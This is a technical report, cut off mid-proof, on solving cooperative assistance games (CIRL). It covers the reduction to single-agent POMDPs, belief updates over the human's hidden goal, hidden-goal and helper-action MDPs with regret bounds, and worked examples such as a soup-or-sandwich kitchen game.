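# Solving assistance games as partially observable decision problems: the reduction, exact algorithms and planners

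## Background: the game, the robot's belief and planning with hidden state

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together when only the person knows the goal. The players are called the human and the robot, though the robot can be any artificial assistant, including software. They share one reward, which depends on a parameter that only the human knows, so the robot has to work out what the human wants while it helps.

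The model comes from research on value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue the goals people actually have. In 2014, Fern and colleagues proposed an early version, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, which treats the human as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the human a second player in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their name for the game, CIRL for short, is still used. They saw two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the reward behind the behavior. First, a robot that adopted an inferred desire for coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because a learner would gain more from seeing where the spare supplies are. When the two share a reward, the robot wants the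 human to have the coffee, and the human has a reason to teach.

Computing good behavior for both players draws on the theory of planning under uncertainty, which is older than assistance games.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the tuple

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$, the set of world states;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
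- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the players take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$;
- $\Theta$, the set of possible goal parameters, with $\theta$ for a single one;
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward that both players receive;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay.

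The game begins with a starting state and a goal parameter drawn at random from the prior. The goal parameter then stays fixed, and only the human observes it. Both players know the prior, and both see the world state at every step and each other's past actions.

The goal parameter can be any information that specifies the task. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of tests that a piece of code should pass. In the paper's experiments, the parameter is the complete plan of a house in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possibilities.

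The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward counts towards the common score. It does not observe the reward's value, which could reveal the goal immediately. In *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek and Amato (2016) write that, by convention in this family of models, the modeler should include any reward an agent can see in that agent's observations.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The robot's policy $\pi^R$ can use the history of states and actions so far, and the human's policy $\pi^H$ can use the same history plus $\theta$. A pair of policies has the value

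$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

the expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over goals and over chance events. The pair with the highest value is the joint optimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. Real people and robots may have had no such meeting. There can also be several optimal pairs, since players can signal in more than one way, and half of one pair may work badly with half of another.

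In this definition, both players act at the same time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) instead have the human act first and let the robot see that action before it responds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can also represent turn-taking in their definition by storing the round number in the world state and ignoring the action of whichever player is out of turn.

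### An example: soup or a sandwich

The following game, invented for this report, is small enough to work through by hand. Its kitchen setting comes from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), but its rules and numbers are different.

The human wants either soup (probability 0.6) or a sandwich (probability 0.4). The robot knows these probabilities and nothing more about the goal. The human acts first and prepares one ingredient, bread or tomato. The robot sees which ingredient the human prepared and then cooks one meal, which ends the game. It can cook either meal after either ingredient. The total reward is the undiscounted sum of the rewards from the two steps.

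| Who acts | Action | Reward if the human wants soup (0.6) | Reward if the human wants a sandwich (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Prepare bread | 1 | 1 |
| Human | Prepare tomato | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robot | Cook soup | 4 | 0 |
| Robot | Cook a sandwich | 0 | 4 |

At the first step, bread gives a higher reward than tomato whichever meal the human wants. But the ingredient is also the only thing the robot sees before it makes the choice worth 4. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) focus on this double role of actions, as sources of reward and as signals, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They study a repeated game in which each round works like the kitchen game, with the human seeing the goal and acting, and the assistant then seeing the action and responding.

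A deterministic human policy for one round is a table with one action for each goal, and a robot policy is a table with one reply for each human action. The kitchen example has four policies of each kind, so there are 16 pairs to compare. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs.

### Planning for one agent with a hidden state

The standard model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state the agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that last assumption. Its hidden states form a set $X$, the agent's actions a set $A$, and the things the agent may observe a set $Z$. After action $a$ leads to state $x'$, the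 agent does not see $x'$. It gets an observation $z$ with probability $O(z \mid a, x')$. The transition probabilities $T$, the reward $R(x, a)$ and the discount factor work as before. (The letter $x$ keeps the hidden state apart from the world state $s$ of the game, which both players can see.)

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the usual reference on POMDPs, points out that a POMDP has no separate category of information-gathering actions. Any action may change the world, give the agent information, or do both, and an optimal plan accounts for these effects together.

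**The belief.** Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief: a probability $b(x)$ for every state, given everything it has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(x') = \frac{\sum_{x} P(x', z \mid x, a)\, b(x)}{P(z \mid b, a)}, \qquad P(x', z \mid x, a) = T(x' \mid x, a)\, O(z \mid a, x').$$

In words, the new probability of a state is proportional to the chance of arriving there and observing what the agent has just observed.

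Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The robot starts with probability one third on each non-goal cell. After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for cells one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second try with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably at the eastern end.

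Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has the correct belief, no further detail of the history would help it choose an action. A POMDP policy can therefore be a function from beliefs to actions.

In an assistance game the robot's uncertainty concerns only $\theta$, and its evidence is what the human does. Write $b$ for the belief before the human's action and $b^+$ for the belief after it. Then

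$$b^+(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta')\, b(\theta')},$$

where $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$ is the probability that a human with goal $\theta$ takes action $a^H$. A goal gains probability when the action is more likely under it than under the alternatives.

This formula contains the human's policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Suppose the robot in the kitchen sees the human prepare bread. If the human prepares bread whatever the goal, the probability of soup stays at 0.6. If the human prepares tomato for soup and bread for a sandwich, it drops to 0. If a human who wants soup picks an ingredient by tossing a coin, while one who wants a sandwich always picks bread, it becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence on the human's policy a distinctive feature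 of assistance games, since an ordinary POMDP specifies the observation probabilities in the problem statement, while here they depend on a policy that the planner has yet to choose.

A robot plan specifies the robot's current action and how it will continue after each possible human action. Malik and colleagues write it as $\sigma = (a, v)$, where $a$ is the action and $v(z)$ is the plan to follow after observation $z$. In their version of the kitchen, where both players prepare ingredients, one plan is to prepare meat now, then prepare more bread if the human prepares bread, more tomatoes if the human prepares tomatoes, and nothing if the human prepares meat. In the soup-or-sandwich game, the robot only needs to wait for the human's move and reply to it, so there are four plans, one for each way of assigning a meal to bread and a meal to tomato.

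**The value vector.** Each plan has a value vector, with one entry for every hidden state:

$$\alpha_\sigma(x) = R(x, a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} \sum_{z} P(x', z \mid x, a)\, \alpha_{v(z)}(x').$$

A vector's entry for state $x$ is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the continuation, if $x$ is the true state. The literature usually calls these vectors alpha-vectors. At the last step there is no continuation, so the entries are just rewards. In the kitchen example, once the human has acted, cooking soup has the vector $(4, 0)$ and cooking a sandwich has $(0, 4)$, where the first entry is for a human who wants soup.

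An agent with belief $b$ values the plan at the weighted average

$$V_\sigma(b) = \sum_{x} b(x)\, \alpha_\sigma(x).$$

With two hidden states, the expected value of a fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them. The best achievable value is the highest of these lines at each probability, which gives a curve made of straight pieces. The curve sags in the middle because an agent that is unsure of the state cannot fit its action to it.

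**The backup.** A backup computes the values at time $t$ from the values at time $t+1$:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{x} b(x) R(x, a) + \gamma \sum_{z} P(z \mid b, a)\, V_{t+1}(b^{a,z}) \Big],$$

where $b^{a,z}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $z$. The agent takes the action with the best sum of expected reward now and expected value later, given that it will have learned something in between.

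A solver works on value vectors because there are infinitely many beliefs and it cannot apply this formula to each one. Let $\Gamma_{t+1}$ be the set of vectors it has kept for time $t+1$. The solver forms every combination of a first action with one plan for each observation, using plans whose vectors are in $\Gamma_{t+1}$. It then computes the vector of each new plan and deletes the vectors that are not best at any belief. The solver repeats this backup from the last time step to the first, a procedure called value iteration.

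Kaelbling and colleagues show that one backup produces $|A| \cdot |\Gamma_{t+1}|^{|Z|}$ candidates before deletion. The set can grow very fast because the number of observations is in the exponent. Deletion often shrinks it a great deal. In an example from the textbook chapter *Exact Belief State Planning*, a caregiver cannot tell whether a baby is hungry, hears either crying or quiet, and can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it. Only two of the 27 two-step plans are best at some belief.

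### Two players with different information

A decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is the corresponding model for a team. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) defines it as a model in which each agent has its own actions and observations, and the whole team earns one reward. The planner may design all the policies together in advance, but during play each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of observations. The agents can communicate only through actions that others can observe.

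The agents' interests coincide completely, but the problem is much harder than a POMDP. A standard test case, which Oliehoek and Amato describe in detail, has two agents in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Each agent can listen or open a door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If both open the treasure door together they earn 20, and if they open different doors they lose 100. Suppose the first agent hears the tiger on the left. It can be 85% confident about the tiger, but only about 75% confident ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$) that its partner heard the same. The partner's action depends on what it heard and on its policy.

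Each agent therefore needs probabilities for what the others will do as well as a belief about the state, and those probabilities depend on the policies that the planner is trying to find. The alternative is to compare joint policies, which specify one policy for each agent, but their number grows rapidly with the number of steps. For the tiger problem, Oliehoek and Amato count 729 joint policies over two steps, about $2 \times 10^{14}$ over four and about $10^{60}$ over six.

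An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, since the human knows something that the robot does not. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the most general version, in which both players may also have private and incomplete views of the world. That version is as hard as any two-player Dec-POMDP. In the basic game, the only private information is $\theta$, which the human knows and which never changes. A human who also knows the prior and the policies can therefore calculate the robot's belief at every step, which the agents in front of the two doors cannot do for each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relied on this narrow gap in information to reduce the game to a POMDP.

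## Assistance when the human's behavior is a fixed model

An assistance game is much easier to solve if the robot's designer knows how the human will behave. Suppose the human follows a known policy $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each action based only on the world state $s$ and the goal $\theta$. The human may act well or badly, but does not adapt to the robot's beliefs or plans. The designer can then treat the human as part of the robot's environment and only has to find a good policy for the robot.

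Laidlaw and colleagues define a best response as the robot policy with the highest value against a given human policy. They credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with proving that finding one is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which they call the assistance POMDP.

### Turning the human into part of the environment

The state of this POMDP is the pair $x = (s, \theta)$. The robot sees the world state $s$, so only $\theta$ is hidden. The robot's actions are the same as in the game, $A^R$. The human's actions become observations, so after each step the robot sees the new world state and what the human just did.

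Malik and colleagues write the probability of a step as a product of three factors:

$$P\big((s', \theta'), a^H \mid (s, \theta), a^R\big) = \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta].$$

The human picks an action, and the world responds to both players' actions. The last factor is 1 if the goal is the same as before and 0 otherwise.

Because the players act at the same time, the robot commits to an action before it sees the human's. Its reward in a hidden state is therefore an average over what the human might do:

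$$\bar{R}\big((s, \theta), a^R\big) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The belief update is the same as in the full game, since the factor $T$ does not depend on the goal and cancels. But the human's policy no longer depends on the robot's belief, so the designer can specify every probability before planning starts and use any standard POMDP solver. The number of robot actions also does not depend on the number of goals.

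The robot's own action does not appear in the belief update, but the robot can still influence how much it learns, because the human's choice depends on the world state, which the robot can change. For example, a person's choice of direction at a junction reveals much more about which room they want than their steps along a corridor, so a robot that helps them reach the junction sooner also gets that evidence sooner.

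This construction does not require the human to be competent. Planning for a person who puts salt in the coffee half the time is no harder than planning for one who never makes mistakes, provided that the robot's model of the person is accurate.

### The kitchen with a human who always prepares bread

Suppose the human in the soup-or-sandwich game always prepares bread, the ingredient with the higher reward. The robot then learns nothing from this choice, and the probability of soup stays at 0.6.

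Of the robot's four plans, only the reply to bread matters. Counting the reward of 1 for the bread, a plan that replies with soup has the value vector $(5, 1)$, and a plan that replies with a sandwich has $(1, 5)$. Their values are

$$0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 3.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 5 = 2.6.$$

The best response is to cook soup every time, for an expected total of 3.4. If the robot knew the goal, the total would be 5.

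Compare the human who tosses a coin between bread and tomato when the goal is soup, but always prepares bread when it is a sandwich. There are three cases:

- With probability 0.3, the robot sees tomato. It knows that the goal is soup and cooks it, for a total of 4.5.
- With probability 0.4, the human wants a sandwich and prepares bread. After bread, the probability of soup is only 0.43, so the robot cooks a sandwich, for a total of 5.
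- With probability 0.3, the human wants soup but the coin lands on bread. The robot cooks a sandwich, and the total is 1.

The expected total is $1.35 + 2 + 0.3 = 3.65$. The coin-tosser gives up 0.5 whenever the coin lands on tomato, yet the pair does better than with the human who always prepares bread. This human does not intend to communicate, so the tomato is informative only because the habit differs between the two goals and the robot models it accurately.

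### Hidden-goal MDPs

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied this kind of problem in detail. Their hidden-goal MDP is the tuple

$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of world states, $G$ a finite set of goals, $A$ the human's actions and $A'$ the assistant's. $T$ and $R$ give the transitions and rewards, both of which may depend on the goal. The human's policy $\pi$ maps a state and a goal to probabilities over actions, and it need not be optimal. $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the distributions of the starting state and the goal. The two players take turns, and the assistant usually has the option of doing nothing.

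If the assistant knows that the goal is $g$, it faces an ordinary MDP in which each transition combines the effects of its own action and the human's response under $\pi$. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of $|G|$ MDPs, one for each goal, with the same states and actions. One of them is drawn at random at the start of each episode, and the assistant does not see which.

Each of these MDPs may be easy to solve separately, but the assistant has to act before it knows which one it is in, and the best action under uncertainty may not be the best action in any of them. For example, doing nothing is often a good choice when the goal is unclear, even though some form of help would be better for each possible goal. The assistant's policy also has to depend on the whole history, since every past action of the human is evidence about the goal.

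Even with this structure, the problem is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case. But Fern and colleagues call the hard cases in their proof pathological, because the human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They therefore looked for a narrower model closer to real assistance.

### Helper actions and a bound on regret

In a general hidden-goal MDP, the human may act so badly that their actions are poor evidence of the goal, may ignore useful help, or may end up worse off because of the assistant. The helper-action MDP is a narrower model that excludes all three problems.

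Each human action $a_i$ has a corresponding helper action $h_i$. The human finds certain actions acceptable in each state for each goal. Before each human move, the assistant offers one helper action $h_i$. If $a_i$ is acceptable, the human takes it and the pair earns 1. Otherwise, the human takes some other acceptable action and the pair earns 0. An assistant that opens doors for someone walking through a building fits this description, because opening the right door saves the person effort and they can ignore a wrong one.

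Fern and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an assistant that knows the goal. The human would accept every offer from that assistant, so regret here is the number of rejected offers.

Their policy is myopic, meaning that it considers only the next offer. It keeps a set $C$ of goals that are consistent with everything the human has done. Let $G(s, a)$ be the set of goals for which action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$, and let $p$ be the prior probability of a set of goals. The policy offers help with the action

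$$\arg\max_{a}\; p\big(C \cap G(s, a)\big),$$

the one that is acceptable under the most probable set of remaining goals.

Every rejection cuts the prior probability of $C$ at least in half. There are two possibilities:

- The offered action was acceptable under at least half of the remaining probability. A human with any of those goals would have accepted, so the rejection rules them all out.
- The offered action was acceptable under less than half. No other action was acceptable under more, or the policy would have chosen it. The human then takes one of these other actions, and only the goals that allow it remain, which is again less than half.

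After $n$ rejections, the probability of $C$ is therefore at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $\theta$ is always in $C$, so $p(\theta) \le 2^{-n}$, and the number of rejections is at most $\log_2 (1/p(\theta))$. Averaging over goals gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(\theta)},$$

where the right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

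As an example, take a computer user who wants one of four folders, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The policy suffers at most one rejection if the user wants the first folder, two for the second and three for each of the others. The average is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 3 = 1.75.$$

The bound does not grow with the length of the task. Over 20 steps, the all-knowing assistant earns 20 and the myopic one earns at least 18.25 on average.

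The assistant does not need to know the prior. If it treats all goals as equally likely, the same argument gives at most $\log_2 |G|$ rejections in every episode, whatever the true probabilities are. The maximum is two rejections with four folders and nine with a thousand. More generally, using a wrong prior raises the bound by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the true prior and the wrong one. In the four-folder example, assuming equal probabilities raises the bound by 0.25, to 2.

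No policy can do much better in general. Fern and colleagues construct a case in which the human walks down a binary tree with a goal at each leaf, all equally likely. At each fork the assistant has an even chance of being wrong, so any policy has expected regret of at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 |G|$. They left closing the remaining factor-of-two gap as an open problem.

The myopic policy is optimal when the human has exactly one acceptable action for each state and goal. The human then takes that action whatever the assistant offers, so every offer yields the same information, and the assistant can choose the one most likely to succeed. When several actions are acceptable, an offer can change which one the human takes, and planning further ahead may improve on the myopic policy.

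For a human with one acceptable action in a deterministic world, Fern and colleagues also found the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They draw the routes to all the goals as a tree and compute its rank. A leaf has rank 0. Any other node takes the highest rank among its children, plus 1 if at least two children share it. The rank of the whole tree is the smallest limit on rejections that an assistant can guarantee. Four goals at the leaves of a balanced binary tree give a rank of 2. If the goals instead branch off one at a time from a single main path, the rank is 1. The assistant keeps predicting that the human will stay on the main path and is wrong once, when the human turns off.

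These guarantees depend on the human accepting every useful offer. If a distracted user overlooks a correct folder once, the assistant removes the true goal from $C$ for good. The guarantees also require wrong offers to be harmless, but in the soup-or-sandwich game the wrong meal carries a penalty of 4. Fern and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for hidden-goal MDPs in general.

### Three tests

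The designer rarely knows the human's policy. Fern and colleagues assume that people act close to optimally. Their initial model gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(K \cdot Q(a, s, g))$, where $Q$ is the value of the action for an unassisted human with goal $g$, and $K$ controls how strongly the model favors high-value actions. The assistant treats this model as a set number of past observations and adds the human's actual actions to them after each episode.

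To choose an action, the assistant averages each action's value over the possible goals, weighted by their current probabilities. This is the QMDP approximation, which ignores the benefit of gathering information. In some versions, the assistant estimates these values with rollouts that simulate one action of its own, followed by a human who finishes the task alone.

Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two simple computer games. In the first, Doorman, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold. The player must open a door to leave a square, and the door closes after one step. After each of the player's actions, the assistant can open a door. The second game is set in a kitchen with eight recipes and two shelves of ingredients. The assistant can open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake, and it can take several actions in a row.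 It is not allowed to pour, because pouring is irreversible. The player cannot ignore what the assistant does in the kitchen, so this game falls outside the helper-action model.

| Game | How the assistant estimated values | Actions without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | Rollouts | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman | Solved in advance | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | Rollouts | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
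| Kitchen | Solved in advance | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The study calculated the numbers without help for a player who makes no mistakes, rather than measuring how people do on their own. If anything, this understates the savings, since real players sometimes took detours.

In Doorman, an assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25% of the actions, and one given the goal would have saved 78%. Even an assistant given the goal can't save every action, because the player always has to open the first door. The assistant still saved about half of the actions when players took roundabout routes. In the kitchen, the version without rollouts tended to wait until the recipe was nearly certain, while the one with rollouts helped earlier.

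Fern and colleagues also tested whether looking further ahead would help, this time with simulated players. In Doorman, a deeper search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but computing time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, the deeper search made almost no difference. These tests favored the deeper search because the simulated players followed exactly the model the assistant was using.

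The third test used real data but no live users. The Task Tracer project's existing folder predictor suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file. The file dialog opened in the first suggested folder, so a correct first guess took no clicks, and choosing one of the other two took one. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 recorded requests in a hierarchy of 226 folders, with a simulated user who accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened the path. The existing predictor averaged 1.37 clicks per request, the new assistant averaged 1.23, and the Windows default averaged 2.6.

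Part of the improvement came from considering folders that the user had never opened. The rest came from treating the user's response as evidence. The old program made one prediction per request, while the new assistant revised its suggestions if the user ignored them and clicked elsewhere.

### When the human's memory is hidden

The hidden part of the state can also be something other than the goal. Fern and colleagues point to COACH, an earlier system that prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. The goal was always the same, but the person's responsiveness was hidden. The POMDP had only 1,280 states, so COACH's designers could solve it exactly.

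Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a user with a faulty memory. The simulated user remembers a sequence of observations, loses some of them over time, and forms a belief about the world from the rest, then acts almost optimally on that belief. For example, someone who looks for a phone in odd places may be searching sensibly, given a mistaken memory of where it was.

The test is a T-shaped maze. The user can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, and must then walk to the arm that has the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with a fixed probability, the decay rate. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each decay rate. With perfect memory, the user glances at the object and goes straight to the correct arm. With a decay rate of 0.4, the user looks for longer before leaving. At 0.7, the user sometimes forgets on the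 way and goes back to check. With no memory, the user does not look and picks an arm at random.

The assistant knows the maze and where the target is. It does not know the user's decay rate or what the user currently remembers, so these are the hidden part of its POMDP. This reverses an assistance game, where the human has the information the robot lacks. But the construction is the same: the user follows a known policy that depends on the hidden state, and the assistant updates its belief from the user's actions.

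A memory makes the problem harder than a fixed goal parameter does, because it changes at every step and the assistant can change it too. The assistant can do nothing, remind the user of an earlier observation for a small penalty, or suggest an action for a larger one. The simulated user always trusts a reminder, but follows a suggested action only when unsure what to do.

The number of possible memory sequences grows too fast for the assistant to calculate its belief exactly, so it uses a nested particle filter. The filter keeps a set of guesses about the decay rate and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user remembers. After each user action, it calculates how likely a user with those memories would have been to take that action, and gives more weight to the guesses that make the action more likely.

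When the assistant only watched, the error in its estimate of the decay rate fell by 90% within 45 steps. After 100 steps the average error was below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some rates were hard to tell apart at first. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, a rate of 0.6 fitted the user's behavior nearly as well for a while.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the assistant to decide when to help. It rarely intervened when the decay rate was 0.3 or lower. For moderately forgetful users, it gave many more reminders and suggestions. For users with a rate of 0.9 or higher, it mostly suggested actions, since they would forget a reminder immediately.

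These results are a best case because all the users were simulated and the assistant had an exact model of their memory, except for the decay rate, which was always one of 11 values. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski arrived at a similar reduction for humans with limited rationality. They model helping such a person as a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, in which the agent is also uncertain about the model's parameters and learns them as it acts.

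### The missing incentive to signal

Fern and colleagues assume that the human is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs. This is reasonable for someone just looking for a folder, but it rules out a human who tries to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this assumption as the main difference from their own game.

They use an example about office supplies to show what is lost. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot sees them and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it.

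Suppose the robot expects the human to act like an expert working alone, who makes two of whichever item is worth more. All values of $\theta$ are equally likely beforehand, and the true value is 0.52. The expert makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the human makes one of each item instead, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each. The human's items are then worth 1 and the robot's 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2, because it conveys that the human's preference is weak.

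Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning is a best response to an expert who ignores the robot, but that the two policies are generally not jointly optimal. People who understand how the robot learns have a reason to act differently from the behavior its model assumes.

Whether a signal is useful also depends on what the robot already believes. Once the goal is clear to the robot, the human has no reason to keep giving up reward to send the same signal, even if the world state has not changed. Laidlaw and colleagues let their human's policy depend only on the state and the goal, and cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But the optimal policies in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result also depend on the robot's belief.

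In the kitchen example, the human who always prepares bread gets soup every time, so the total reward is only 1 when the goal is a sandwich. Preparing tomato as a signal would lose this human 1, much less than the 4 that the right meal is worth. But the signal would only work if the robot replied to tomato with a sandwich, and a robot that plans for this human has no reason to prefer one reply to tomato over another. Its model gives tomato a probability of zero under both goals, so Bayes' rule does not define a belief after tomato. Without a robot that understands the signal, the human has no reason to send it, so a planner has to choose both policies together to find a convention that works.

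## Rewriting the two-player problem as one coordinator's problem

The human and the robot know different things during play, which makes it hard to plan for both at once. But a planner can do all its work before the game starts, when neither player has private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn an assistance game into a problem with a single decision maker. Their method is known in control theory as the common-information approach. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) developed it in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* for teams of controllers that share part of what they observe.

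### Common and private information

A controller's knowledge at any moment has two parts. Common information is what every controller on the team knows, such as past actions that all of them saw. Private information is everything else the controller knows.

Nayyar and colleagues introduce the idea with a team that acts only once. Two controllers see a common signal, and each also sees its own private signal, then chooses an action. Every signal and action has two possible values. A controller can face four combinations of signals, so it has $2^4 = 16$ possible policies, and there are $16 \times 16 = 256$ pairs of policies to compare.

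The planner has fewer pairs of rules to compare if it treats each value of the common signal separately. Once that value is fixed, each controller's rule needs only two entries, one for each value of its private signal. Each controller has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs. The planner evaluates 16 pairs for each of the two values of the common signal, a total of 32 instead of 256.

This works because the rules chosen for one value of the common signal don't affect what happens under the other. But the planner can't split the problem by private signal. A controller doesn't see its partner's private signal, so its best action depends on what the partner would do for each value of that signal, and the planner has to choose the entries of the two rules together.

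Nayyar and colleagues imagine that a coordinator makes these choices. The coordinator sees only the common information. It gives each controller a rule, called a prescription, which the controller applies to its private information to get its action.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) gives an example with two devices that share a communication channel. Each device observes whether it has a data packet to send but not whether the other has one, and if both transmit at once, both transmissions fail. The coordinator doesn't observe which devices have packets, but it can still tell one device to transmit if it has a packet and the other to stay silent.

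### The coordinator's POMDP

When the team acts over many steps, the coordinator hands out new rules at every step. Nayyar and colleagues show that it then faces a POMDP with these parts:

- The hidden state consists of the state of the world and the private information of every controller.
- An action is a set of rules, one for each controller.
- An observation is whatever becomes common information after the step.
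- The reward is the team's reward.

For the coordinator's problem to be a POMDP, it must have a hidden state such that, given that state and the rules the coordinator chooses, earlier events don't affect the probabilities of what happens next. Nayyar and colleagues need two conditions for this. First, common information can only grow, so the coordinator never forgets anything. Second, what a controller keeps in its private memory can't depend on the common information. If it did, the hidden state would have to include the whole common history.

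The construction applies to any Dec-POMDP, but it may not help much. If the controllers never share their observations, each one's private information is its entire history, so the hidden state grows at every step. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) cautions that not every Dec-POMDP has common information to exploit.

### The coordinator in an assistance game

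Assistance games suit this reduction because all states and past actions are common information, and the only private information is the goal parameter $\theta$, which the human knows and which never changes.

The coordinator therefore gives the human a decision rule $\delta$, a table with one action for each possible goal. The robot has nothing to look up, so its rule is just an action. The coordinator's action is the pair $(\delta, a^R)$, and its hidden state is $x = (s, \theta)$. After each step it observes the human's action and the new world state. One step has the probability

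$$P\big((s', \theta'), a^H \mid (s, \theta), (\delta, a^R)\big) = \mathbb{1}[a^H = \delta(\theta)]\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbb{1}[\theta' = \theta]$$

and the reward $R(s, \delta(\theta), a^R; \theta)$.

This POMDP is almost the same as the one for a fixed human model, except that the coordinator chooses both the human's and the robot's behavior at every step.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 1. For any assistance game with world states $S$ and goal parameters $\Theta$, there is a single-agent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. For every policy pair in the game, this POMDP has a policy that earns the same sum of discounted rewards.

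With 100 world states and 10 goals, the POMDP has 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. If the human instead received a new private binary signal at every step and had to remember them all, there would be more than a million possible private histories after 20 steps. In exchange for the small hidden state, the POMDP has a large number of actions, which Malik and colleagues say is exponential in the number of goals.

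### Why the two problems have the same solution

The theorem shows only that the coordinator can do anything a pair of players can do. To find the joint optimum by solving the POMDP, we also need the converse, that the players can do anything the coordinator can. Nayyar and colleagues prove both directions for their general model. For assistance games the argument is short. Let $h_t = (s_0, a^H_0, a^R_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$ be the common history at time $t$.

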